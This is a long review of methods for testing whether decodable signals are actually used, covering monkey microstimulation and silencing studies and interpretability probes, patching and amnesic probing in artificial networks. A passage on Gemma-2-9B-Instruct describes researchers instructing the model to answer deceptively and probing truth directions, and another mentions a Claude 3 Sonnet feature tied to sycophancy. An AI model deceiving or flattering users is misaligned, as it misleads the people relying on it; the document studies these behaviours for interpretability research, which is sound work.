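An experimenter can get past these limits by changing the signal. Salzman, Britten and Newsome (1990), in *Cortical microstimulation influences perceptual judgements of motion direction*, passed a small electric current into MT while monkeys judged the direction of moving dots. Neighbouring cells in MT tend to prefer similar directions, so a current in one spot strengthens the signal for one direction. The motion was near the limit of what the monkeys could discriminate, so the current could affect their reports. Salzman, Murasugi and colleagues (1992), from the same laboratory, described the work more fully in *Microstimulation in visual area MT*.

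Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003), in *Microstimulation of visual cortex affects the speed of perceptual decisions*, used a similar design. They placed the dots where the cells near the electrode would respond best and made them drift in either the cells' preferred direction or the opposite one. They applied the current on half of the trials, so they could compare reports of the same motion with and without it. In these experiments, stimulation made the monkeys more likely to report the direction that the stimulated cells preferred. In the 2003 study, it also affected how quickly the monkeys decided.

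The direction of the shift matters more than its existence. A current that only disturbed the monkeys might have made them guess more often, but it would not be expected to shift their reports towards whichever direction the stimulated site prefers. In the example of the tone that opens a gate, this is like changing the pitch rather than silencing the tone. It shows that the response of later parts of the brain depends on which MT cells are active, which is the property that carries the information about direction.

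Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) combined this with two other findings. Chemical lesions of MT made monkeys worse at the task, and MT cells were sensitive enough to the motion to account for how well the monkeys normally did. Together, the three findings are strong evidence that monkeys use MT's information about motion, much stronger than any one of them alone.

Current from a stimulating electrode can travel along nerve fibres in both directions and excite connected areas, so the cells that changed the choice may not be the ones next to the electrode. Even if they are, the brain's response to an imposed signal may not show how much it relies on those cells without stimulation.

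A shift in one kind of judgement also doesn't show that the cells serve only that judgement. Many MT cells also respond to binocular disparity, the small difference between the images in the two eyes that helps animals see depth. DeAngelis, Cumming and Newsome (1998), in *Cortical area MT and the perception of stereoscopic depth*, pointed out that this response does not guarantee that the cells contribute to seeing depth. But stimulating MT influenced monkeys' judgements of whether a surface was near or far, so the brain can use cells in MT for depth as well as for motion.

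### Silencing MT and LIP

Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, compared MT with the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), part of the parietal cortex that is active when monkeys plan eye movements. The monkeys watched a series of brief motion pulses and again reported the overall direction by looking at one of two targets. During the motion, an LIP cell that responds to one target gradually fires more if the motion favours that target and less if it favours the other. Its firing changes faster when the motion is stronger. This pattern looks like a record of the evidence building up. The average choice probability was 0.70 in LIP and only 0.54 in MT.

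Someone with only these recordings might well have concluded that LIP was more important for the decision. Katz and colleagues then injected muscimol into each area and used nearby electrodes to check that the cells had gone silent. In six sessions with MT silenced, the monkeys' sensitivity to the direction of motion fell by 68.5 per cent. Sensitivity recovered when the researchers moved the display to a part of the visual field that the silenced cells don't cover, so the drug had not simply made the monkeys drowsy or inattentive. In 21 sessions with LIP silenced, sensitivity fell by 3.7 per cent, which was within chance variation, and the monkeys did not start to favour either target.

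The injections into LIP did affect behaviour in a control task, in which two targets flashed briefly and the monkey could look at the remembered position of either. With LIP silenced on one side of the brain, monkeys chose targets on the opposite side of the visual field less often, and their eye movements to that side were less accurate. So the silenced cells contributed to this task, although their signals about motion seemed to be unnecessary for judging it. Katz and colleagues suggest that LIP may receive these signals as feedback from areas that make the decision, or that the signals may emerge from long training.

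The comparison is a direct counterexample to the idea that the signal most closely associated with a choice drives it. LIP's activity depends on the motion as well as the choice, so measuring intersection information would probably not have exposed the problem. But the evidence about LIP is a failure to find an effect, and an animal can use a signal even if it can manage without it.

### A change in training

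The depth judgements allow a comparison within a single brain area. *Structure and Function Come Unglued in the Visual Cortex* (Wallisch and Movshon, 2008) describes two tasks given to monkeys. In the coarse task, the monkey sees a flat surface of dots within a cloud of other dots and reports whether the surface is nearer or farther than the point the monkey is looking at. The difference in depth is large, but the cloud makes the surface hard to pick out. In the fine task, there is no cloud, and the monkey reports whether a disc of dots is slightly in front of or behind a ring around it.

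Uka and DeAngelis (2006), in *Linking Neural Representation to Function in Stereoscopic Depth Perception*, examined MT's part in coarse and fine depth judgements. Many MT cells are sensitive enough to disparity to support fine judgements. But silencing MT impaired only the coarse ones, so the monkeys did not need these cells to make fine judgements.

Chowdhury and DeAngelis (2008), in *Fine discrimination training alters the causal contribution of macaque area MT to depth perception*, trained monkeys on a coarse depth task and then on a fine one. When the monkeys had learned only the coarse task, silencing MT severely impaired their performance. After they had also learned the fine task, silencing MT impaired neither kind of judgement, although the MT cells' responses to depth had not changed.

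MT and LIP differ in their connections, the format of their signals and much else, and any of these differences might explain why silencing one mattered more. In the depth experiment, the animals, the area and the coarse task were the same before and after the fine training. If the cells still responded to depth as before, they carried the same information in the same format. The monkeys' judgements changed in how much they depended on that information, and no measurement of the information in MT could have revealed this.

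Chowdhury and DeAngelis infer that later areas began to take their information about depth from somewhere other than MT. They suggest that MT's signals are not reliable enough for the fine task, so learning that task led the areas that make the decision to switch to a better source, which they then used for the coarse task too. Wallisch and Movshon mention V4 and inferotemporal cortex as possible sources. Similarly, Liu and Pack (2017) found in *The Contribution of Area MT to Visual Motion Perception Depends on Training* that silencing MT either impaired monkeys' judgements of motion or hardly affected them, depending on how the monkeys had been trained.

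The switch is a plausible explanation, but fine training might instead have given the monkeys a second source of information without removing the first. Their coarse judgements could then have depended on MT when it was working and on the other source when it was not, so MT would have been dispensable but still in use. Stimulating MT after the fine training would help decide between these explanations, because the current should still shift coarse judgements if MT still contributes to them.

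### Redundancy and compensation

Silencing a signal can fail to reveal that a system uses it. Suppose two signals, x₁ and x₂, always equal B, and a consumer copies x₁, switching to x₂ only if x₁ goes silent. Silencing either signal alone leaves the output unchanged, so an experimenter might conclude that the consumer uses neither. Silencing both would show that it needs at least one of them. Flipping each in turn would show which one it is copying, because the output would flip with x₁ but not with x₂ while x₁ was working.

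A brain with no spare signal ready at first may still be able to find one. Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated at two time scales*, suspected that such compensation had hidden LIP's role. They silenced LIP on one side of the brain in four monkeys. Two judged the direction of moving dots, and two judged which of two targets had appeared first. The researchers first mapped the cells that stay active while a monkey remembers a target, and aimed to silence most of them. They estimated that they silenced about one and a half times as much tissue as Katz and colleagues had. They used muscimol in three monkeys and, in the fourth, a drug that silences cells they had made sensitive to it.

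All four monkeys at first became less likely to choose the target on the side opposite the silenced area. In sessions with a clear bias, they were right about 60 per cent of the time when the correct target was on that side, and 80 to 100 per cent when it was on the other. The bias then faded and had almost gone by the five-hundredth trial, although the cells were still silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, the initial bias was also smaller in later sessions. Averaging over a long session, or over many sessions in a well-practised monkey, could hide such an effect.

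Katz and colleagues had looked for signs of compensation within and across sessions and found none. In six further sessions, they put both targets on the same side to make it harder for LIP in the other half of the brain to take over, and the monkeys still did well. Jeurissen and colleagues answer that the smaller injections probably left many of the relevant cells working, which could have made any effect weaker and compensation faster. They add that the display in that experiment may have given the monkeys little reason to accumulate evidence over time.

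The later experiment makes it hard to deny that LIP influences these decisions, but it is less clear that the monkeys were using LIP's information about the motion. Silencing LIP in one hemisphere mainly shifted their choices to one side, with inconsistent effects on their ability to tell the directions apart. Jeurissen and colleagues reply that this is to be expected, because the other LIP was intact and carries evidence for both targets. But Katz and colleagues found a similar shift in a task with no motion to judge. LIP may contribute a tendency to look towards one side, which a monkey rewarded for correct answers could learn to correct. Outside the task, two of the monkeys still strongly preferred treats on the unaffected side at the end of the session, when the bias in the task had faded. This fits that reading but doesn't establish it.

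Compensation occurs in MT as well as LIP. *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT* (2018) used light to silence small groups of MT cells with similar preferred directions. This changed the monkeys' choices and their confidence, but the effects weakened over tens of minutes, and some compensation took less than a second. Because stimulation provides strong evidence that monkeys use signals from MT, a silencing effect that fades is compatible with use.

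Compensation could become an excuse for any failed prediction. It is a more convincing explanation when an effect appears on early trials and later fades, as Jeurissen and colleagues found. If there is no effect even at the start, anyone who appeals to compensation has to suppose that the brain already had another source or switched to one almost at once. Researchers could test that by also silencing the suspected source, if they know where it is.

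### The spread of an intervention

Finding an effect can mislead too, because silencing one area changes the signals in others. *Integrating motion and depth via parallel pathways* reports that silencing the indirect route to MT, through V2 and V3, made MT cells much worse at distinguishing depths. Their ability to distinguish directions suffered less. If a monkey then made more mistakes about depth, the mistakes alone would not show whether later areas had lost a signal from V2 and V3 or one from MT.

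In *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions*, researchers silenced the superior colliculus, a midbrain area that helps control eye movements. The monkey then decided more slowly, and LIP cells fired over a quarter faster just before it committed to a choice. The researchers concluded that the superior colliculus normally helps to end a decision once LIP activity is high enough. Someone who saw only the monkey's behaviour might have attributed the slower decisions to a loss of evidence.

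Damage to one brain area can stop another from working properly by depriving it of its usual input, even if that input carried no information about the feature. Neurologists call this diaschisis. Like the gate that opened for a tone of any pitch, the second area may need only excitation, not information about the feature.

Good controls reduce this problem. In the experiment by Katz and colleagues, moving the display restored the monkeys' performance, so silencing part of MT had not disabled the later areas altogether. Those areas could still have lost excitation that they needed for judging motion in the affected part of the visual field. Stimulation helps rule this out, because the monkeys' reports shift in the direction that the stimulated cells prefer. A more direct test would have to replace one pattern of firing with an equally strong one that carried different information about the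 motion. That requires control over many cells at once, which is difficult in a brain but much easier in an artificial network, where researchers can set every activation to any value.

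## Probes and interventions in artificial neural networks

Researchers can read every number that an artificial neural network computes, change any of them, and let the computation continue. The network works in stages called layers, and the numbers a layer computes for a given input form its activation vector. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a feature of the input from activation vectors, so it does the same job as a decoder of brain activity.

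This access removes several problems that neuroscientists face. Researchers can record every unit, and they don't need drugs that might spread into neighbouring tissue. If a researcher runs a network twice on the same input and changes one number the second time, that change accounts for any difference in the output. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, compares this to a fire investigator using a time machine to go back, remove one suspected cause and see whether the house still burns down.

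Harding points out in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that a complete account of a network's arithmetic reveals very little about how the network handles information about higher-level properties, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular. Researchers use probes because they can't determine this from the arithmetic.

### Control tasks and amnesic probing

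An activation vector usually preserves most of the information in the input, so a powerful enough probe could compute many features itself, regardless of what the network had computed. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in 2019. Suppose a probe predicts each word's part of speech from a language model's activations. The researcher sets up a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label, so that "cat" might always count as a verb and "runs" as an adjective. These labels follow no pattern, so a probe can get them right only by memorising each word's label.

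Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as the gap between its scores on the real task and the control task. If a probe scored 97 per cent on real parts of speech and 95 per cent on arbitrary ones, its success would mostly reflect its capacity to memorise. A control score of 70 per cent would give more reason to attribute that success to the activations.

A selective probe may still have learned the wrong feature. Yetman describes an experiment in which Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to separate true statements from false ones using the activations of the language model LLaMA. The probes were right between 72 and 97 per cent of the time, but their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the statements, in some cases to below chance. The probes had probably learned a feature that correlated with truth in the original statements but not in the negated ones.

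A failed probe can mislead too, because the researcher may have chosen the wrong labels. Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT on transcripts of the board game Othello that listed only the moves. Only non-linear probes could decode from its activations whether a square held a black piece, a white piece or none. Nanda and colleagues then relabelled the pieces as "mine" or "yours", and a linear probe succeeded. They also shifted the activations so that the probe read one of "your" pieces as "mine", and the network's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. This change is much better evidence that the network uses this information than the probe's accuracy is.

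In 2021 Elazar and colleagues introduced a more general test for use, called amnesic probing. They trained a linear probe for a property, then removed from the activations the direction the probe used. They repeated this with new probes trained on what was left until no linear probe could recover the property. They then ran the rest of the network on the altered activations to see how much worse it performed. For comparison, they also removed the same number of random directions. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) report in *Decodability is Not Causality* that Elazar and colleagues found that how well a probe could decode a property need not correlate with how important the property was for the task.

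### Harding's test for use

Amnesic probing removes a property from the network's activations, but a drop in performance shows use only if the removal changes little else. Harding tries to define a good removal precisely. On her account, a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information to perform a task, and the pattern could misrepresent the property. She means these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not a strict definition.

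When the language model BERT fills the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us", it correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". One hypothesis is that a certain layer carries information about whether the subject is singular, and that later layers use this information to predict the verb.

Harding's test begins with a probe that can predict the property from activation vectors it wasn't trained on. If L is the probe's average loss in bits, meaning the average of log₂(1/p) where p is the probability it gave to the correct label, then the mutual information between the property Z and the activations h satisfies

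I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − L.

If singular and plural subjects are equally common, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe that always gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.15 bits, so the activations carry at least 0.85 bits about the subject's number.

The researcher must then consider how the later layers might decode that information. Nobody knows this in advance, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for those layers. The decoder's dictum relied on a single linear classifier, whereas Harding considers every successful probe that plausibly fills this role. She suggests including only probes that are linear and no larger than necessary, but allows that evidence about a particular network could overturn either restriction.

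Next, the researcher changes the activation vector so that all these probes become less certain about the property. Harding measures a probe's uncertainty by the entropy of its prediction. If a probe gives "singular" a probability of 0.99 before the change and 0.5 after, the entropy rises from 0.08 bits to 1 bit.

The change must also leave other information intact. If it scrambled the information about which noun goes with the verb, BERT might predict the wrong verb even if it had never used the information about number. Harding therefore requires that probes for other properties make nearly the same predictions after the change as before.

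Finally, the network continues from the altered vector. On Harding's account, it uses the information if its output gets worse in the expected way. In an example she credits to an anonymous referee, a model gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent before the change. If each then gets 50 per cent, the model's output no longer reflects the subject's number. If "was" gets 99 per cent and "were" 1 per cent, the model may do worse at predicting the next word, but it still matches the verb to the subject. Requiring the output to worsen in the expected way serves the same purpose as the direction of the shift in the experiments that stimulated MT.

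Harding's test for misrepresentation replaces information instead of removing it. Suppose BERT misclassifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher shifts BERT's vector for the word until the probes classify it as a noun, without changing anything else. If BERT becomes more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical, the original vector misrepresented the word. Dretske had to look for such errors in a creature's history of learning, whereas this test needs only the trained network and a task. But the test assumes that the vector is about parts of speech, so it can't show which of two correlated features the vector misrepresents.

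No experiment can fully carry out the test, because nobody can train every plausible probe or check every other property. Harding regards it as an ideal that experiments approach to different degrees. Amnesic probing falls short of it in two ways. A non-linear probe can sometimes still recover the property after the removal, so later layers might too. The removal is also more drastic than necessary, because it makes the linear probes as uncertain as possible, which increases the risk of disturbing other properties.

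### Tasks, errors and content

Yetman agrees with Harding about information and mostly about use, but objects that her criteria make representation relative to a task. A person's map of Toronto explains how they get from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, and also how they could get between any two other places in the city. Yetman thinks that if a network represents a feature, the representation should similarly help explain the network's behaviour in all the tasks where the feature matters. He therefore asks whether the state enables robust behaviour related to the feature, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances.

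Harding made her criteria relative to a task to avoid the question of whether a language model's states refer to anything in the world. Yetman's alternative still depends partly on tasks, because he concedes that a behaviour's robustness depends on the task and the environment. In one of his examples, BERT judged whether one sentence follows from another partly by checking whether they shared the same words. This worked on common test sets but failed on one designed to expose it. In practice, his objection is a reason to try the same intervention on several tasks. If removing information about grammatical number impaired BERT's choice of verbs but not its choice between "himself" and "themselves", testing only one of these choices would give a misleading impression.

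Yetman also rejects the misrepresentation criterion. Harding included it because she wanted errors in a representation to explain a network's failures, but Yetman points out that a system can fail with an accurate representation and succeed with an inaccurate one. Someone who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, and a driver whose map is wrong about everything except the highways will do well on the highways. These are good objections to the idea that accuracy always explains success, but weaker objections to the criterion itself, which requires only that error be possible, as it is for both maps.

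The philosopher David Chalmers raises a different doubt about the criterion in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He suggests that any good theory of content must allow for misrepresentation, but that the possibility of misrepresentation does not help determine what the content is. He thinks most theories determine content by information (what causes a state), by use (what the state causes), or by both. He reports a widespread view that neither is enough alone. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition and democracy. Use works better for those concepts but often leaves the content indeterminate.

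His discussion of methods for studying language models illustrates why showing that a model uses an activation doesn't settle what the activation represents. Meng and colleagues found that activations in a model's middle layers were important for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". By adjusting those layers, they got the model to put the tower in Rome and advise tourists to fly there. But when the prompt was "Rome has a tower called", the edited model did not produce "the Eiffel Tower". These results leave it unclear whether the researchers had changed a stored fact about the tower or something closer to a habit of following certain words with others.

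Information alone can also be misleading evidence of representation. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic studied its model Claude 3 Sonnet with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few components from a very large set. One component was active when the model was being sycophantic. Chalmers notes that someone can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so the component may indicate a trait of the model without representing anything. The case for representation is stronger for another component, which responded to both text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it. When the researchers amplified this component, the model began to talk obsessively about the bridge.

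Chalmers doesn't say what should happen when information and use conflict. In the earlier two-part signal, requiring both information and use would exclude the unused x₂ but leave open whether x₁ represents A or B.

### A network that counts objects

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, tested both what information a vision transformer carries and what information it uses. This kind of network divides an image into patches and keeps a separate vector, called a token, for each one. It also has a classification token, which isn't tied to any patch and gathers information about the whole image for the final answer. Tokens exchange information at each layer through a process called attention. Huang and Chang trained a standard 12-layer network to count black squares and rectangles, from 1 to 10 in each image, until it made no mistakes.

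The test for information used linear probes trained to read the count from a single token. In the middle layers, the probes did poorly on tokens for patches that contained objects but were right over 90 per cent of the time on the classification token. In the final layers, they were right over 90 per cent of the time on the object tokens too.

Huang and Chang tested for use with activation patching, copying tokens from a run on one image into a run on another. One image contained objects A and B, and the other contained only A, in the same place. If A's token carried information only about A, copying it between runs would change nothing. But in the middle layers, copying it from the two-object run into the one-object run changed the answer from 1 to 2, and copying it the other way changed the answer from 2 to 1. In the final layers, copying object tokens had no effect. Copying the classification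 token affected the answer only in those layers.

In the final layers, the object tokens carried an easily readable count, but the answer did not depend on it. The network's design partly explains this. If the network takes its answer from the classification token, nothing in an object token can affect the answer after the last exchange between tokens, though a probe would still find the count there. This is an unusually clear case of information that a network carries but doesn't use, and it is consistent with the earlier point that dropping unneeded information saves an artificial network no computation.

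The evidence that the middle object tokens affected the answer without carrying much information is less clear. A linear probe reading one token can't detect a count that several tokens carry jointly, or that one token carries in a non-linear format. The tokens may also have carried a rougher signal than the exact count. When Huang and Chang copied a token from an image with three objects into a run on an image with one, the answer rose to 2 but never to 3. A signal meaning roughly "more than one" could have this effect and still be of little help to a probe that had to give the exact number.

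It is also uncertain whether the count in the middle classification token went unused. Huang and Chang suggest that later layers were still writing information from the object tokens into that token, which could have overwritten the copied count. A researcher could test this by blocking those transfers and copying the token again. If the answer then followed the copied count, the network would at least be able to use it. Huang and Chang found the same general pattern in 20 pairs of images, but they used only one network and very simple pictures.

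### Splitting a probe's direction

Even when a probe finds a direction that affects the output, some parts of that direction may affect it more than others. Tiwari and colleagues investigated this in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model from Google. They instructed the model to respond deceptively to factual statements by answering "True" or "False". They used a probe at the model's twentieth layer whose direction separated true statements from false ones. Given one of each, the probe ranked them correctly 98 per cent of the time.

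Removing the whole direction changed the model's answer for 18.1 per cent of the statements, while removing random components changed it for under 1 per cent. The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 possible components. They ranked these by how closely they aligned with the probe's direction, and separately by how much a small change in each would affect the answer. Two components were in the top 16 of both lists. This is far more than chance would produce, but the other 14 components closest to the probe's direction were not among the 16 to which the answer was most sensitive.

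The researchers removed different sets of 16 components. For each set, they measured how many answers changed and how far the probe's reading moved, as a proportion of its original size.

| Components removed | Answers changed | Shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and activity together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
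| Highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the components most aligned with the probe moved its reading three times as far as removing those high on both lists, but changed half as many answers. A smaller change to the activations can't explain the smaller effect on answers, because removing the most aligned components took away 13.9 per cent of the vector's length, compared with 5.7 per cent for the others. Selecting components by the probe's weights alone would therefore have picked the wrong ones.

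The probe's reading may still have been relevant to the answers. The set of components that moved the reading furthest also changed the most answers. The researchers had chosen that set by how active each component was as well as by its alignment. The contrast also shrank when they ranked the components on half the statements and tested them on the other half. In that test, components high on both lists changed 12.2 per cent of answers, and an equal number high only on the probe's list changed 8.5 per cent.

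It is less clear that the model used the effective components as information about truth. In a sample of 800 statements, removing the components high on both lists changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. But the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the 800, so it had far more opportunities to change in that direction. Tiwari and colleagues think the removal took away evidence in favour of "True". However, components that inclined the model to answer "True" whatever the statement could produce much the same result. By Harding's standard, removing components that the model used as information about truth should make its answers depend less on whether the statements are true. Counting the changes separately for true and false statements would help to show whether this happened.

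### Reading and steering a robot's progress

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things people may mean when they say that a network represents a feature. The feature is weakly decodable if a linear probe can read it from activations on inputs like those the probe was trained on. It is strongly decodable if the same probe still reads it correctly after someone changes the inputs the feature depends on. It is steerable if changing the probe's reading from inside the network makes the network act as it would if the feature had really changed.

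They applied these definitions to π0.5, a network that controls a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. The feature was progress, which they measured as the fraction of time remaining until the arm finishes its task. A linear probe at the first layer of the network's language model accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in progress. More powerful probes did far better on the real values than on shuffled ones, so memorisation could not explain their success.

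The researchers then changed the instruction but not the images, for example from "put the pear onto the plate" to "put the apple onto the plate". An arm halfway through moving the pear has made little or no progress with the apple. But the probe's reading hardly changed, which suggests that it depended on the images alone. The researchers then trained a new probe at a later layer, including examples with changed instructions and labelling those examples as showing no progress. This probe did respond to the instruction, but it accounted for only 33 per cent of the variance under the original instructions.

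To test steering, they moved the activation vector z along the probe's direction w:

z′ = z + (Δ / ‖w‖²) w

This intervention changes the probe's reading by exactly Δ. Bhardwaj and colleagues set Δ to 0.2 to make the arm seem a fifth of the task further along. Probes at the later layers detected no change in progress, and the arm's actions did not start to resemble those at the later stage of a demonstration. The researchers concluded that progress can be decoded but not steered.

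This intervention failed, but that is weak evidence that the network doesn't use information about progress. The researchers steered with the first-layer probe, whose reading did not respond to the instruction, rather than the later probe, whose reading did. The right action also depends on where the arm and the objects are, so a network that used progress might still not produce a later action while its cameras showed the arm in an earlier position. Monitoring the robot doesn't require the network to use the signal. Bhardwaj and colleagues could detect when the arm was in an unfamiliar situation by checking whether the probe's reading had stalled.

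### Activations the network never produces

An intervention on a feature can also change a network's output even if the network does not normally use that feature. Harding warns that an intervention may push an activation vector so far from its usual values that the network behaves strangely. Suppose a unit's activation always lies between 0 and 1, and the next layer responds to it only above 5. Setting the unit to 10 changes the output, although the unit never affects the output in normal operation.

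The experiment with the Golden Gate Bridge component carries this risk. Yetman reports that when the researchers held the component at ten times its original activation, the model even generated text identifying itself as the bridge. This shows that the later layers can respond to the component in a way that fits the inputs that activate it, but it is weaker evidence about what the component does at its ordinary strength.

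Setting an activation to zero can be just as unnatural. If a unit's activation is 4 for singular subjects and 6 for plural ones, then 0 is not a neutral value, and the next layer may treat it as extremely singular. Replacing 4 with 6 would better test whether the network uses the unit for number. Tiwari and colleagues checked that their model still always answered "True" or "False" and that removing the components only slightly changed its predictions for the next word. These checks make it unlikely that general disruption explains their results, but they don't show that the model could have produced the altered vectors itself.

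An intervention can also create an unusual combination of values that are each normal on their own. If two units always agree, changing only one of them creates a pair of values that the network has never produced. Researchers often can't avoid this, because changing one signal without the other is the only way to find out which one the network uses. They can at least keep each value within its normal range.

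### Pathways that are idle in normal running

An intervention can also send an effect along a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda drew attention to this in 2023. A network with three units illustrates the problem. The first two, x₁ and x₂, always equal B, which is 0 or 1. The third, x₃, is always 0. The output is

x₁ + 2x₃,

so in normal running it equals x₁, and therefore B. The unit x₂ is idle because nothing reads it, and x₃ is idle because it never varies.

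A researcher notices that the sum x₂ + x₃ predicts B perfectly and tests whether the network uses it by patching. In a run where B is 0, the researcher raises the sum from 0 to 1, its value when B is 1, by increasing x₂ and x₃ equally, so that each becomes 0.5. The output is now 0 + 2 × 0.5 = 1, the same as if B had changed. The network therefore seems to use x₂ + x₃ to carry B, even though all the sum's information about B came from x₂ and the patch changed the output only through x₃.

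Removing the direction would mislead the researcher in the same way. When B is 1, reducing x₂ + x₃ to 0 along that direction leaves x₂ at 0.5 and x₃ at −0.5. The output falls from 1 to 0, so the network seems to depend on the information in the sum, although it gets B from x₁.

The researcher could discover the mistake by changing each unit separately. Changing x₂ alone has no effect, and x₃ never varies unless someone changes it. This is harder in a real network, because signals may lie along directions that involve thousands of units, and a researcher has to decide how to divide them up.

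Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that even intuitively good explanations can count as illusions by the definition Makelov and colleagues used. They also argued that the illusions found in practice came from how the researchers had trained and evaluated their interventions. Their reply bears on how often the problem occurs and how to recognise it, but the three-unit network shows that it can occur. Searching for whichever direction changes the output most is especially risky, because it can find a combination such as x₂ + x₃ just as easily as x₁.

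### Removing too much or too little

Removing information about one feature may damage information about another, even if the two features are unrelated. Suppose later layers read whether a word is singular or plural from the first entry of an activation vector, and the word's role in the sentence from the sum of the first two entries. If the vector is (3, 1), the sum is 4. Setting the first entry to 0 removes the information about singular or plural but also reduces the sum to 1, so the network may make errors because the information about the word's role has been damaged.

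Removing too little of the information about a feature can hide a network's use of it, as redundancy does in the brain, because later layers may still recover the information from another copy or from a format that the probes missed. Tiwari and colleagues cite Canby and colleagues, who emphasise that an intervention must be both complete, removing all the target information, and selective, preserving the rest.

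Removing more directions makes it more likely that all the information about a feature is gone, but also more likely that other information is lost with it. Harding suggests comparing the intervention with random changes of the same size. She also proposes building the control into the intervention, by searching for a change that alters the probes' readings for one property while penalising any change in their readings for others.

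### What an intervention has to match

To support a claim of use, an intervention should reproduce the effect that a real change in the feature would have through the signal. For the sentence about the man and the children, the natural comparison is a run with "men" in place of "man". The intervention should give the signal the value it has in that run, act through a route that normally varies with the subject's number, and leave all other information as it was with "man". The output should then shift towards "wave" rather than merely get worse.

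The comparison also shows how large the effect is. Suppose that replacing "man" with "men" lowers the probability of "waves" from 0.99 to 0.01, but changing the signal alone lowers it only to 0.95. The network may use the signal, but either most of the effect of the subject's number reaches the verb in some other way or the intervention missed part of the signal. If a random change of the same size also lowers the probability to 0.95, the drop is no evidence that the information in the signal made the difference.

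Copying activations from the second run is an easy way to get realistic values, but Harding points out that it assumes the network represented the second sentence correctly. If the network had represented "men" as singular, the copied vector would contain the same error. The method also requires pairs of inputs that differ in only one respect, which are hard to construct for most features outside simple grammatical examples.

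When two features always occur together, even a perfectly matched intervention can't separate them, because a signal for one is equally a signal for the other. Harding recommends looking for inputs where one feature occurs without the other and intervening on those. If there are none, she accepts that it may be indeterminate which feature the activations represent.
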